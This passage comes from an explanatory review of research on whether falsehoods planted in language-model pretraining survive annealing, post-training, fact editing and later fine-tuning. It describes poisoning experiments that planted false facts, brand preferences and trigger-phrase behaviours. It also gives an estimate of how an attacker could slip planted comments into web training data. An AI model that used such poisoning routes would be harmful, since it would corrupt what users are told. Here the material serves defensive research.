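| *WSM* | 100 billion tokens | High-quality data | 0 |
| *MiniLingua* | Last 10% of training | 30% high-quality, the rest ordinary web text | 0 |
| *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* | 100 billion tokens | A separate high-quality collection | 10% of the earlier constant rate |
| *Index SLM Technical Report* | Last 10% of training | A larger share of curated data | 10% of the peak in a related test |

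All four use a warmup-stable-decay schedule in at least some runs. This schedule keeps the learning rate high for most of training and lowers it only in the final stage, so the model trains on the curated data while updates are still fairly large. The older cosine schedule lowers the rate gradually throughout training, so the rate is low by the end.

The *Index SLM Technical Report* has the most informative comparison. Adding curated data in the last 10% of training gave the best benchmark score, 38.10, under the warmup-stable-decay schedule. Under the cosine schedule, the same change slightly lowered the score. The developers suspect that the model needed time to adapt to the new mixture and that the learning rate was too low by then.

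A rough calculation supports them. Under a cosine schedule that falls from the peak learning rate to 10% of it, the rate averages about 11% of the peak over the last tenth of training. Under a warmup-stable-decay schedule that makes the whole descent linearly in that tenth, it averages 55%, so the curated data get about five times as much total learning rate. But the result comes from a single comparison with small differences in score, and the developers plan further tests.

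No single length is best for the final stage. Bergsma and colleagues examined an earlier experiment in which curated data worked best over the last 40% of training, and the recipe of OLMo 2 13B, which used such data for only the last 5.7%. In both cases, the curated data fell where the curve they predicted from the run's settings was low. They also continued training a finished 3.9-billion-weight model on 18 billion tokens, 1.3 billion of which were rich in mathematics. Placing the mathematical data halfway through worked better than placing it at the end for all three learning rates they tried, though the gains were small.

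None of these results shows whether annealing corrected any particular falsehood. Benchmark scores can rise because a model has become better at mathematics, at following a question's format or at recalling facts it never had wrong.

### What a final stage would need to correct a falsehood

A curated final stage can correct a false claim directly only if its data mention the point in question and the training updates are large enough to change the model's answer.

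A curated collection can be excellent overall and still contain nothing that contradicts a particular error. Such collections often favour mathematics, code and reference works, which will usually mention the capital of France many times but may never give the date of a minor battle. If a collection has 100 billion tokens, or about 100 million documents of 1,000 tokens each, and one document in ten million states the correct date, the model trains on that date ten times.

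If the curated data doesn't address a false claim, the final stage only trains the model on unrelated text, and such training didn't remove the false capitals that Tian and Rizoiu had planted. Annealing might even protect a falsehood, since models forget more slowly at lower learning rates.

If the text does state the truth, how far the margin moves depends on the size of the updates and the number of mentions. Correct statements in the last few updates may have little effect. Those very early in training may lose their influence, and later copies of the falsehood can offset them. The best place for correct statements is probably after the last known copy of the falsehood, while the learning rate is still well above zero. Developers could use a re-evaluation curve to choose that point, although Bergsma and colleagues tested it on code and mathematics, not on corrections.

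A limited search found no experiment that plants a falsehood early in pretraining and then anneals the model on curated text. Zhao and Zhu used the closest order of data, but their early data contained outdated facts rather than planted falsehoods, and they kept the learning rate constant in the added stage. Tian and Rizoiu planted falsehoods but did not correct them with curated text.

A direct test would start with a model that had learned the falsehood and a clean control. Researchers would anneal copies of both on the same curated text, with and without documents that state the fact correctly, at a higher and a lower learning rate. Comparing copies with and without those documents would show whether coverage matters, and comparing learning rates would show how large the updates need to be. The researchers would also have to measure the margin and test downstream use.

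## Does post-training remove falsehoods learned in pretraining?

If annealing leaves a falsehood in place, post-training might still remove it. To test this, researchers have to plant the falsehood during pretraining and then post-train the model. Tian and Rizoiu's experiments can't test this, because their Llama and Gemma models went through post-training before they learned the false capitals. At least two groups have used the right order, and their results differ.

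### A hundred planted comparisons

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models from scratch in five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters. Each model trained on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. Fifty of the planted claims were factual errors, such as that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest or that Napoleon was born before Julius Caesar. Another fifty promoted a product over its competitor, such as Citroën over Renault, and the researchers chose which product to favour at random.

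For each comparison, GPT-4o wrote 50 questions, each with two opposite answers. The researchers turned 40 questions and their planted answers into short chats, scattered these through the pretraining data, and kept the other 10 for testing. If the poisoned text was split equally among the comparisons, each got about a million tokens.

The models then went through instruction tuning on general conversations and on safe replies to harmful requests, followed by preference training on the same datasets. Zhang and colleagues scored each model by whether it gave the planted answer a higher probability than the opposite one, and compared the result with that of an unpoisoned model of the same size. For the factual errors, this score records which answer was more probable, but not by how much.

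The poisoned models favoured the planted answers more often than the unpoisoned ones did, for both facts and products, both after instruction tuning and after preference training. Zhang and colleagues report the increase at each model size only in a bar chart with a scale from 0 to 25 percentage points, so on balance the poisoning changed the preferred answer in at most about a quarter of comparisons. Zhang and colleagues saw no clear pattern with model size.

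The effect also appeared in free writing. After all its post-training, the 7-billion-weight model wrote that Texas is slightly smaller than California and gave wrong areas for both states to support this. Texas is about 1.6 times as large as California.

Zhang and colleagues report no scores from before post-training, so how much of the effect it removed is unknown. They show only a sample from that stage, in which the 7-billion-weight model recommends HP printers over Epson's, as planted. They also planted three behaviours that a trigger phrase sets off, and one of these shows why the earlier scores matter. In their 2024 preprint, they credited safety training with overwriting this behaviour, but in the published version they concluded that the models had never reliably learned it.

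### Survival without a correction

General chat and safety data rarely include questions like whether Mont Blanc is taller than Everest. For most of the planted claims, post-training was therefore just further training on unrelated conversations. The falsehoods survived because nothing corrected them, so the experiment can't show whether a correction would have removed them.

The models had also learned less than a finished product would. They were trained on 100 billion tokens, about 5% of the dataset for the original OLMo models. The unpoisoned versions averaged 47 to 51% on eight benchmarks, compared with 56% and 63% for the fully trained OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion weights. Some of them may never have learned the true answer to a planted comparison, in which case post-training would have had little to bring out in place of the false one.

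### A preference that nearly vanished

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, measured planted preferences before and after instruction tuning. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights, each with one planted preference (Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna). The planted text was always a question and an answer, labelled as user and assistant in some models, labelled "Q" and "A" in others, and unlabelled in the rest. They instruction-tuned the models on chat and safety data that contained no planted text, and did no preference training.

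The table gives the increase in preference for the planted brand, in percentage points, over an unpoisoned model of the same size. Planted text made up 0.1% of the pretraining tokens.

| Model size (weights) | User/assistant labels, before tuning | User/assistant labels, after tuning | No labels, before tuning | No labels, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 | +17.7 | +9.0 |
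| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 | +19.4 | +7.7 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 | +19.6 | +2.0 |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 | +17.4 | +0.1 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 | +18.2 | −0.3 |

Before tuning, the planted text had a similar effect on models of every size. With user and assistant labels, tuning removed about 60% of that effect in the smallest model and at least 86% in the two largest. Without labels, almost no measurable effect remained in the two largest models. After tuning, the amount of planted text mattered little. Cutting it a hundredfold reduced the effect on the largest model from 19.0 to 11.2 points before tuning, but only from 2.6 to 2.3 points afterwards.

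Post-training may have removed the planted preference here without any text that contradicted it, but the tests before and after tuning used different formats. Graf and colleagues questioned the pretrained models in the same format as the planted text, and the tuned models in the assistant's chat format. The preference may have survived in the old format without carrying over to the new one. In the three largest models, the effect of unlabelled text faded most, which fits this explanation because unlabelled text looks least like a chat. But in the two smallest models, that effect lasted best. Questioning the tuned models in the original format would help show whether the preference survived.

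The choice of products also makes the result harder to interpret. Instruction tuning may teach a model to reply that both brands have their strengths. Both answers that the test compares could then be unlikely, and knowing which one scores higher would not help much in predicting what the model writes. A question about the height of Everest is less likely to get such a reply.

It is unclear why more seems to have survived in Zhang and colleagues' models. The amount of planted text doesn't explain the difference, since Graf and colleagues' largest model, at the 0.1% rate, trained on about 52 million tokens for its one preference, about 50 times the average for each comparison in Zhang and colleagues' study. But Zhang and colleagues used different instruction data and wrote their planted chats in the formats of five existing assistants, which might make a preference less dependent on any one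 format. No one has yet varied these conditions one at a time.

### How such text could reach a training set

Graf and colleagues also estimated whether an outsider could get planted text into pretraining data through comments on web pages. They simulated this with pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and a set of filters that the Allen Institute uses. Comment sections appeared on 3.4% of the pages. The program that extracts a page's text kept the comment in 71.9% of those cases, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters:

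0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

If the attacker tried every page in the archive, about one page in 750 would carry the planted comment into the training set. The comments averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens, so at an assumed 1,000 tokens per document they would make up about 0.007% of the training text. That is between the two lower rates that Graf and colleagues tried, 0.001% and 0.01%. The lower of these shifted their largest model by 11.2 points before tuning and 2.3 points after it, and the higher shifted it by 18.7 points before and 3.3 points after.

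Some developers have a model rewrite web text into cleaner prose before training on it. When Graf and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini for this, the planted claim survived in 65.3% of documents, but both the claim and its question-and-answer format survived in only 34.3%. Rewriting might therefore weaken a claim's later effect on an assistant, even when the claim survives.

### Teaching the specific truth

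Besides adding unrelated conversations, post-training can teach the model the truth about a particular claim, make it more cautious in general, or change the style of its answers. Only teaching the truth targets the model's preference between the true answer and the false one.

Preference training suits this purpose because it compares two answers directly. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) builds on a common method called direct preference optimization (DPO). For a preferred reply and a rejected one, DPO uses the loss

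loss = −ln σ(β × m), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here β is a constant, and m is the change in ln p(preferred) − ln p(rejected) since preference training began. If the preferred reply is the true answer and the rejected one is the falsehood, m is the change in the margin.

The loss pushes the margin upwards with a strength proportional to 1 − σ(βm), where m is the margin's increase since the start of training. At the start, m is 0 and this factor is 0.5, however strongly the model prefers the falsehood. Suppose the margin starts at −5 and β is 0.1. When the margin reaches zero, m is 5 and the factor is still 0.38, about three-quarters of its starting value. The push therefore continues past the point where the model would answer a quiz correctly, which should produce a safer margin than training that stops there.

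DPO can fail to correct a falsehood in two ways. Its loss depends only on the relative likelihood of the two answers, so a model can reduce it by making Berlin much less likely without making Paris more likely, and a third city may become more likely instead. Also, if raters preferred a fluent false reply to a clumsy true one, DPO would strengthen the falsehood. The 2026 study addresses such pairs with F-DPO, a version that uses a true-or-false label for each reply to correct cases where the preferred reply is less factual.

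Training against a specific error requires rejected replies that contain it. *PretrainRL* (2026) samples the model's own wrong answers, pairs them with the correct one, and applies DPO during pretraining. A falsehood to which the model assigns a high probability should appear often in these samples, so developers would not need to know in advance which falsehoods the model had learned, though they would still need the correct answer to every question they asked.

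Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers is an alternative, but *PretrainRL* calls it too inefficient for the huge number of facts in pretraining. It also has trouble correcting firmly learned falsehoods, because it can reward a true answer only if the model produces it. If the model gives the true answer with a probability of 0.0001, the chance that this answer appears at least once in 16 samples is about 0.16%. DPO avoids this problem because the developer supplies the true answer.

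There is some evidence that training on preference pairs works better than training on correct answers alone. In *Exploring the Generalizability of Factual Hallucination Mitigation via Enhancing Precise Knowledge Utilization* (2025), DPO improved factual accuracy more than supervised fine-tuning, even with less training data. Both methods worked better on text the model itself had generated. With DPO, each doubling of the number of pairs improved accuracy by about the same amount.

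As its title suggests, that study aimed to help models use knowledge they already have. Such training could help a model that learned both the truth and the falsehood in pretraining. It may do less for a model that saw only the falsehood, unless the training pairs cover that claim. All three studies address factual errors in general, so they don't measure how well preference training would remove a planted falsehood.

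### Teaching caution

A model that learns to express doubt will state fewer falsehoods, but its preference between a false answer and the true one may stay the same. Suppose a model gives the false answer a probability of 0.6 and the true answer 0.1. Training it to reply "I'm not sure" about half the time might reduce these to 0.3 and 0.05. The model would then repeat the falsehood half as often, but the false answer would still be six times as likely as the true one, a margin of −ln 6, or about −1.8. The model would therefore improve greatly on a test that counts false statements but not on one that compares the probabilities of the two answers.

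Comparisons of models before and after post-training suggest that caution and factual knowledge are at least partly separate. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) tested versions of Llama-3.1-8B on pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They copied activations from the true statement into the model's processing of the false one, one position at a time, and recorded where this shifted the model's answer towards "true".

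The resulting maps were almost the same before and after post-training, with correlations of about 0.98 or higher on seven sets of statements. The researchers set the weaker values to zero before comparing the maps, which hides small differences. Activations copied from the pretrained model into the post-trained one also nearly always worked, but the reverse often failed. Post-training evidently added new ways of representing facts while leaving the old ones usable.

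Du and colleagues then looked for directions in the activations that separate true statements from false ones, and harmful requests from harmless ones. The truth direction stayed similar through post-training, while the refusal direction changed. A model can therefore learn when to refuse without much change in how it represents truth. But refusing a harmful request differs from admitting doubt about a fact. The researchers also tracked ordinary knowledge and did not plant any falsehoods for post-training to remove.

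### Swapping the instruction data

If post-training mainly changes the style of answers, two different base models should remain different after the same instruction tuning. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) tested this for cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgment. One example is anchoring, where a model chooses a higher amount in a budget question if it is first asked, "Do you intend to allocate more than 74%?"

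The researchers took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. They trained each model on each dataset with three random seeds, then scored the results on 32 biases. Models that shared a pretrained base had more similar scores than models that shared instruction data:

| Models grouped by | Average distance within a group | Average distance between groups |
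|---|---|---|
| Pretrained base | 1.18 | 1.33 |
| Instruction data | 1.24 | 1.28 |

The same pattern appeared in Llama 2 and Mistral models that other developers had tuned on one of two shared datasets. But even when grouped by base model, models in the same group were only about 11% closer together than models in different groups.

Some of these biases were barely visible before instruction tuning. On one test of whether a model judges valid arguments by how believable their conclusions are, OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 scored −0.03, where 0 means no bias. After tuning on their usual instruction data, OLMo fell to −0.32 and T5 rose to 0.50. When Itzhak and colleagues tuned each model on the other's dataset, most of the OLMo models still scored below zero and most of the T5 models still scored above it. Pretraining apparently determined the direction of the bias, even though the bias became visible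 only after tuning. If falsehoods behave the same way, testing a model only before post-training could miss some of them.

That comparison is loose, because a bias is a general habit and a planted falsehood is a single claim. The two base models also differ in architecture, size and pretraining data, so the experiment can't show that particular documents caused their biases. An experiment could avoid that problem by swapping instruction data between two models that differ only in whether their pretraining data included a planted falsehood.

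## Is the old claim still stored after the answer changes?

A planted preference that disappears during instruction tuning may be gone, or the model may still store it but not express it. We can't tell which from the model's answers alone, because an answer flips as soon as the margin between the two claims crosses zero, and the old claim may still be a close second. The step law also stops counting updates at that point. Some researchers therefore look inside the model by undoing part of a weight change, measuring the probability of sentences the model no longer produces, or reading its activations.

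Whether a model still stores the old claim may depend on how its answer changed. Ordinary training makes small changes to weights throughout the network over many updates, whereas an editing method calculates a change to one or a few layers and applies it at once. The clearest evidence that old facts survive comes from editing, so it may not apply to a falsehood corrected through training on text.

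### How an editing method replaces a fact

Modern language models are transformers, which keep a vector of numbers for each position in the text and pass it through a series of layers that each add to it. A layer has two main parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes the vector at each position separately.

ROME (2022) and MEMIT (2023), two widely used editing methods, rest on the hypothesis that MLPs act as a memory for facts. When a model reads "Marie Curie discovered", a matrix W in one of its MLPs receives a vector k that encodes the subject and returns a vector that helps to produce "radium". To make the model answer "krypton", ROME finds an output v* that would lead to krypton, then adds a correction to the matrix so that

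(W + abᵀ)k = v*

Here b is a vector that responds strongly to k and weakly to other subjects. If bᵀk = 1, then a is v* − Wk, the target output minus the original output. MEMIT makes similar changes in several consecutive layers and can insert many facts at once.

Researchers usually call an edit successful if the model gives the new answer. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) suspected in *One Mask to Rule Them All* that the old answer survives. Earlier work had found that transformers retrieve facts through several redundant pathways, and that later layers compensate when someone disables an earlier one. These findings made it puzzling that changing a single layer could erase a fact.

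### One mask for thousands of edits

To find out, they trained a mask, a grid of ones and zeros the same size as the edited matrix. Multiplying each weight by the matching entry in the mask sets some weights to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. They trained one mask on 3,000 ROME edits, each in its own copy of the model. The training favoured masks that put the original answer ahead of the inserted one, removed at most about 10% of the weights, and kept the model's other predictions close to those of the unedited model.

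They then applied the mask to 1,700 edits they hadn't used to train it. For MEMIT, they inserted 1,000 facts together, trained a mask on one of the edited layers, and tested it on 1,000 other facts.

| Method and model | Weights removed from the layer | Unseen edits reversed | Top answer same as before the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights) | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
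| ROME, Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

An edit counts as reversed if the original answer becomes more probable than the inserted one. Before masking, the original answer was already more probable in 7.2% of cases for MEMIT in GPT-2 XL and in less than 2% for every other combination of editing method and model.

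The mask can't have supplied the original answers, because it was the same for every fact and the test facts played no part in its training. For ten kinds of relation absent from its training, it still reversed 77% of ROME edits in GPT-2 XL and 59% in Llama. A cruder method, zeroing the 30% of weights that an edit had changed most, reversed over 90% of edits in both models.

The mask also did not work by damaging the layer. ROME edits had raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 17.8 to 44.5, and masking lowered it to 25.7. In the other models, masking changed perplexity much less and sometimes raised it.

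Holmov and colleagues also traced how the edit changed the model's answer. In GPT-2 XL, the layer that ROME had edited pushed towards the new answer about 35 times as strongly as it normally pushed towards the original one. Attention in later layers amplified this signal, while the later MLPs behaved much as before. The mask removed the amplification, and the model gave the original answer again. The researchers conclude that ROME and MEMIT override the old fact without erasing it.

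In a final test, they applied the mask before editing with ROME, and the share of successful edits fell from 98% to 38%. ROME evidently relies heavily on the masked weights but can sometimes succeed without them, so they overstate slightly when they conclude that edits need these weights.

A developer who corrects a falsehood with one of these methods should therefore expect it to remain in the model. An edit leaves most layers unchanged, so any copy of the falsehood in those layers survives. Training on corrective documents may be different, because it can change every layer and keeps adjusting the model for as long as the old answer increases the loss.

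### Twenty facts in a row

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) looked for lost facts after ordinary fine-tuning. They used LoRA to train Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-weight model, on twenty invented facts one after another, merging the added weights into the model after each fact. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10°C. After the last fact, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen if each fact had been taught as a repeated statement, and 46% if each had been taught through varied examples.

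The researchers also tracked the log-probability of a standard sentence stating each fact. They rescaled it so that 0 was its value before the model learned the fact and 1 its value just afterwards, much as Chang and colleagues had done for their invented passages. Across three runs with repeated statements, the model failed every question about an earlier fact in 54 cases. In these cases, the sentence's log-probability still kept a median of 69% of its gain.

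Of the model's 327 wrong answers about these facts, 225 contained material from a fact it had learned later. The later facts seem to have taken over the model's responses to questions in general, while much of the effect on the earlier sentences remained. O'Neill and colleagues interpret this as lost access rather than erasure, but acknowledge that the evidence is indirect and that they did not recover the lost answers.

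Part of the 69% could have other explanations. The model had trained repeatedly on a sentence very similar to the test sentence, so it may have retained the wording without retaining the fact in a usable form. Training on twenty strange claims might also make strange claims more probable in general. Measuring the same change for invented facts the model had never learned would show how large this effect is.

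The repeated training also hurt performance more broadly. Even in the model trained on varied examples, the average score on a small set of mathematics, general knowledge and formatting questions fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. Some of the failures on earlier facts may therefore have happened because the models had become worse at answering questions of any kind.

### Hidden facts and eroded facts

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* offers a more detailed account of how ordinary training can hide a fact. In its experiments with OLMo 2 1B, recall of old facts collapsed, recovered and then slowly eroded as the model learned about invented people. The researchers reproduced this pattern in a two-layer network that stores each fact as a link between a key and an answer. The key stands for the question, and has the form

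k = √α μ + √(1 − α) e

The vector μ is the same for all facts, just as questions about different people's hometowns share most of their words. The vector e is specific to one fact, and α determines how much the keys have in common. The network's first layer turns the key into an internal state h. While the network trains only on new facts, the state of an old fact moves at the rate

dh/dt = −(1/n) Σ (k_new · k_old) δ_new

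where n is the number of new facts, the sum runs over all of them, and δ_new is the gradient of a new fact's loss with respect to its own state.

Because the specific parts of two keys barely overlap, k_new · k_old is close to α for every pair. Every old state therefore shifts by about the same vector, −α times the average gradient. If the new answers all come from one part of the vocabulary, this shift makes answers from that part more likely. The model stops giving old answers from elsewhere in the vocabulary, although the old states keep nearly the same positions relative to one another.

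The common shift happens much faster than the model learns individual facts. What the new facts share acts on every state with weight α, while each new fact's own gradient acts on its own state with weight 1/n. In the simulation, α was 0.5 and n was 128, so α was 64 times as large as 1/n.

Recovery depends on a normalisation step, which rescales every state to a fixed length. If the common shift has grown to three times the length of the part that identifies a fact, and is at right angles to it, the identifying part has only 1/√(1 + 3²), or about 32%, of the total length after rescaling. At first this helps with the new facts, because their identifying parts still point to wrong answers. Once the network has learned the right answers, the shift hinders recall, and training reverses it. This also reverses the shift for the old facts, so the network can recall them again without any further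 training on them.

Erosion comes from small overlaps between the specific parts of the keys. These overlaps push each old state in a slightly different direction, and the pushes accumulate. Reversing the common shift does not undo these pushes.

The researchers tested this explanation in OLMo 2 1B by following 422 facts that the model knew before fine-tuning. The total change that fine-tuning makes to a weight matrix is a sum of matrices of the form abᵀ, the same form as a ROME edit. For every weight matrix in the transformer's layers, they subtracted the largest term in this sum. In the model trained on invented people, this largely removed the collapse and left only the slow erosion. In the model trained on real products, where recall had never recovered by itself, it restored most of the old facts. Subtracting a random matrix of the same form and size made no difference.

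The subtraction also removed some of the new facts, so the old ones might have returned only because it undid part of the training. To check this, the researchers compared the altered and unaltered models at the same accuracy on the new facts. Once the new facts were partly learned, the altered model still recalled more old facts. This is better evidence of hidden knowledge than the log-probabilities of single sentences, because the model produced the old answers.

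Other facts were harder to recover. In a small transformer trained from scratch, new facts whose answers came from the same pool as the old ones caused slow, steady forgetting with no recovery. In the two-layer network, removing the common shift barely helped the old facts whose answers were in the same part of the vocabulary as the new answers. During the same training run, a model can stop outputting some facts that it still stores and gradually lose others.

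The study did not test corrections, since none of its new facts contradicted an old one, but its theory can be extended to them. A correction usually has the same subject as the falsehood and answers the same question, so their keys would be nearly identical. Their overlap in the formula above would be close to 1 instead of α, and the correction would act directly on the falsehood's own state. The two-layer network gives only one set of answer probabilities for each key, so enough corrective training should completely replace the falsehood in that network. A full language model could still produce the falsehood when the question is worded differently, because the key would then overlap less with the correction's.

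### When later falsehoods displace truths

Churina and colleagues tested the reverse case, training models on false statements that contradicted specific facts they already knew. In their experiments, this continued pretraining displaced facts that Qwen2.5 models had learned in their original pretraining.

The researchers compared the two answers at each layer using the logit lens, which converts an intermediate layer's vector to word scores as if it came from the last layer. They then subtracted the false answer's score from the true answer's. In the 3-billion-weight model, which has 36 layers, the average difference over 52 questions stayed near zero through most of the network, then dropped steeply in the last layers. At the last layer it was −7.3 when all the training statements were false, −4.5 when 90% were, and −1.5 when half were. When only 10% were false, it stayed positive.

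On a question about the fastest animal, the correct answer, "cheetah", led until about layer 28, when "tiger" overtook it and finished 11.5 points ahead. Churina and colleagues suggest that the false training may have disrupted the final choice of an answer without destroying the stored knowledge.

However, the lens gave "cheetah" a lead of about 18 points before the first layer, where the vector encodes only the last token of the prompt and can't depend on the question. Some of the early lead must therefore come from the method. The long lead in the middle layers also wasn't typical, since the average lead there was close to zero.

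Patching in a clean model's activations restored the preference for the truth in up to 56.8% of cases and worked best at layers 29 to 36 of the 3-billion-weight model. That weakens the case that the poisoned model still stored the truth, because by those layers the clean model has mostly chosen its answer and the poisoned model has few layers left to run. A patch at the last layer practically copies the clean model's answer. Patching early layers had little effect, but this doesn't prove that the truth was gone, because even in a clean model the copied vector contains little information about the answer at that stage.

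Patching also worked less well when the model preferred the falsehood more strongly, especially in the larger of the two models compared. Firmly learned falsehoods were therefore harder to reverse, however much of the truth the model still stored.

The models' explanations of their false answers are just as ambiguous. One model, trained on data in which half the statements were false, had learned to name the *Lusitania* as the supposedly unsinkable ship that sank on its maiden voyage in 1912. When asked to explain, it wrote that the White Star Line had built the ship and that more than 1,500 people had died. Those details belong to the *Titanic*. The model may have attached its old knowledge of the *Titanic* to a new name, or it may have learned the details from the false documents.

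### Traces of the order of training

Activations can also show when a model learned something. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on questions and answers about 16,000 famous people. They replaced every name with a random alias so the model could not use what it had already learned about these people. They divided the people into six groups and trained the model on one group after another.

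Linear probes could tell people in the first group from people in the last with over 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, even for people the researchers had left out of the probes' training. Differences in the size of the activations or in the model's confidence did not fully explain the result. When the researchers trained the model on an earlier group again, that group's average activations moved to the most recent end of the scale.

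They next trained the model for 30 epochs, or passes through the data, on a mix of all six groups. The probes' accuracy fell to about 63%, with most of the drop in the first few epochs. Probes did no better than chance on a model trained only on mixed data, so the remaining signal must have come from the original training order. This information didn't help the model fit the mixed data, but it apparently persisted because removing it would have barely improved the fit.

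A model could in principle use such a signal to tell a correction from an older falsehood. One model learned two groups of aliases in sequence, then received extra training in naming the stage at which it had learned each alias. It named the right stage for 79.8% of the aliases left out of that extra training. The researchers do not claim that models use the signal when answering ordinary questions, and they did not train the model on conflicting facts.

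The main result is also weaker evidence about corrections than it might seem, because each group contained different people, while a falsehood and its correction are usually about the same subject. In an experiment closer to that case, Krasheninnikov and colleagues included every person in both of two training stages but used different questions in each. Probes identified a question's stage correctly only about 60% of the time, and mixed training removed this signal completely. A model therefore seems much less likely to keep a lasting record of which claim about Paris came first than of when it last trained on Paris.

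### What recovering a fact proves

Recovering a falsehood in an experiment proves at most that the model still stores it. The stored falsehood may be easy to measure and still have no practical effect.

Suppose learning a sentence raises its log-probability from −60 to −40, and later training removes 31% of the gain, leaving it at −46.2. The sentence is then about a million times as likely as before the model learned it, but the model still has only about a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of writing it. Nobody using the model would see it unless some prompt made it far more likely.

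The strength of this evidence also depends on how much help the experimenter provides. A patch from a clean model can supply the answer itself. The mask and the subtraction contain none of the facts they restore, so those facts must come from the model. But the subtraction requires a copy of the weights from before fine-tuning, and subtracting the entire weight change would bring back every old fact even if the fine-tuned model had retained none of them. The OLMo result is informative because subtracting one component per matrix was enough, while subtracting a random component of the same size did nothing.

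Tests on the unaltered model are more relevant to ordinary use, which involves no masks or subtractions. Tian and Rizoiu's corrected models had smaller margins than their clean controls and were more likely to use the false capital when told to. These results are a better reason to worry about a corrected falsehood than a trace that appears only after someone changes the weights.

None of these five studies planted a falsehood, corrected it with ordinary text and then looked for it inside the model. A researcher could do this by training two models on the same corrections, one poisoned with the claim that Berlin is the capital of France and one clean control, then subtracting the largest component of the resulting weight change from each. If only the poisoned model then answered "Berlin", and subtracting a random component did not have the same effect, the correction would have hidden at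 least part of the falsehood. If neither model answered "Berlin", and both did equally well on tasks that depend on knowing the capital, any trace left in the activations would matter little for ordinary use.

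## When does a corrected falsehood return?

A falsehood that remains stored in a model can resurface when a question depends on the fact without asking for it, when a prompt lacks a helpful cue, or after a later round of fine-tuning. Researchers have tested these triggers mostly on updated facts, edited facts and material that someone had tried to make a model unlearn. Very few tests involve a falsehood that a model learned from training text and that later training text corrected.

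### Questions that depend on the fact

Rewording a question, the mildest trigger, did not bring back the false capitals in Tian and Rizoiu's corrected Llama and Gemma models. Questions that require reasoning from a fact are a harder test. They come from knowledge-editing benchmarks of 2023 and 2024, which were built to test whether an edit had the right "ripple effects" on related answers.

Li and Goyal (2025), in *Memorization vs. Reasoning*, used such questions to study how Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B handle updated facts. They picked 1,000 people, companies, events and other subjects, chose a fact about each that the models had already learned, and invented a change to it. One invented change was that the Edinburgh International Science Festival had given up all private sponsorship. GPT-4o wrote five news articles about each change, and these were mixed with real news about the same subjects.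 The invented articles made up about 6% of the mixture's 55.7 million tokens. Li and Goyal then trained both models for one pass over the mixture.

Multiple-choice questions tested recall. One version offered the update and three false statements, and the other replaced one of the false statements with the old fact. The table gives the results for Llama and Mistral, in that order, when the models wrote out what they recalled about the subject before answering.

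| Training | Chose the update, old fact not offered | Chose the update, old fact offered | Chose the old fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9% / 26.4% | 3.3% / 2.7% | 87.6% / 91.8% |
| Ordinary continued pretraining | 41.5% / 34.5% | 17.3% / 4.2% | 67.2% / 88.3% |
| Rewritten copies of the articles added | 41.1% / 58.9% | 19.7% / 40.4% | 66.1% / 41.4% |
| A passage of the model's own about the subject placed before each article | 60.7% / 71.0% | 45.1% / 34.5% | 45.4% / 57.8% |

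After training, the models could often tell the updated fact from misleading alternatives, but many still chose the old fact when it was an option. Training loss on the articles about a change was almost the same whether or not the models later answered the question about it correctly.

To test reasoning, Li and Goyal wrote 60 questions by hand about changes that both models had identified correctly in the multiple-choice tests. Each question asked for a list and left out the subject's name. For example, the answer to "What events does Baillie Gifford still sponsor?" should no longer include the science festival. The models repeated the old fact in 78 to 85% of their answers and stated the update in 0.3 to 3%.

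The update worked better than its figure suggests, because a correct list can omit the festival, and the researchers counted such an answer as neither old nor new. The questions were also hard. Even with the right article in the prompt, the old fact appeared in 25.5% of answers. Still, the model did much better when it read about the change in the prompt than when it had trained on it.

Li and Goyal also tested whether the models retained the old facts. They put "Today's Date: December 2023" in the prompt and asked the models to label each old statement true or false. The models labelled over 97% of them true. The researchers wanted this result for updated facts, but it would be a failure for a corrected falsehood. A model that treated the correction as a change in the world, as if France had moved its capital from Berlin to Paris, could still name Berlin when asked about an earlier year.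 It is unclear how much the date affected the answers, because the researchers report no comparison with a later date, and the models often preferred the old facts even without that date in the prompt.

The guessing game is the nearest equivalent for corrected falsehoods. Li and Goyal's models fell back on the old fact, whereas the corrected Qwen models that failed the game mostly picked cities that were neither the true answer nor the planted one. A wrong answer to a related question therefore does not by itself show that the old claim has returned.

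### Questions without a date

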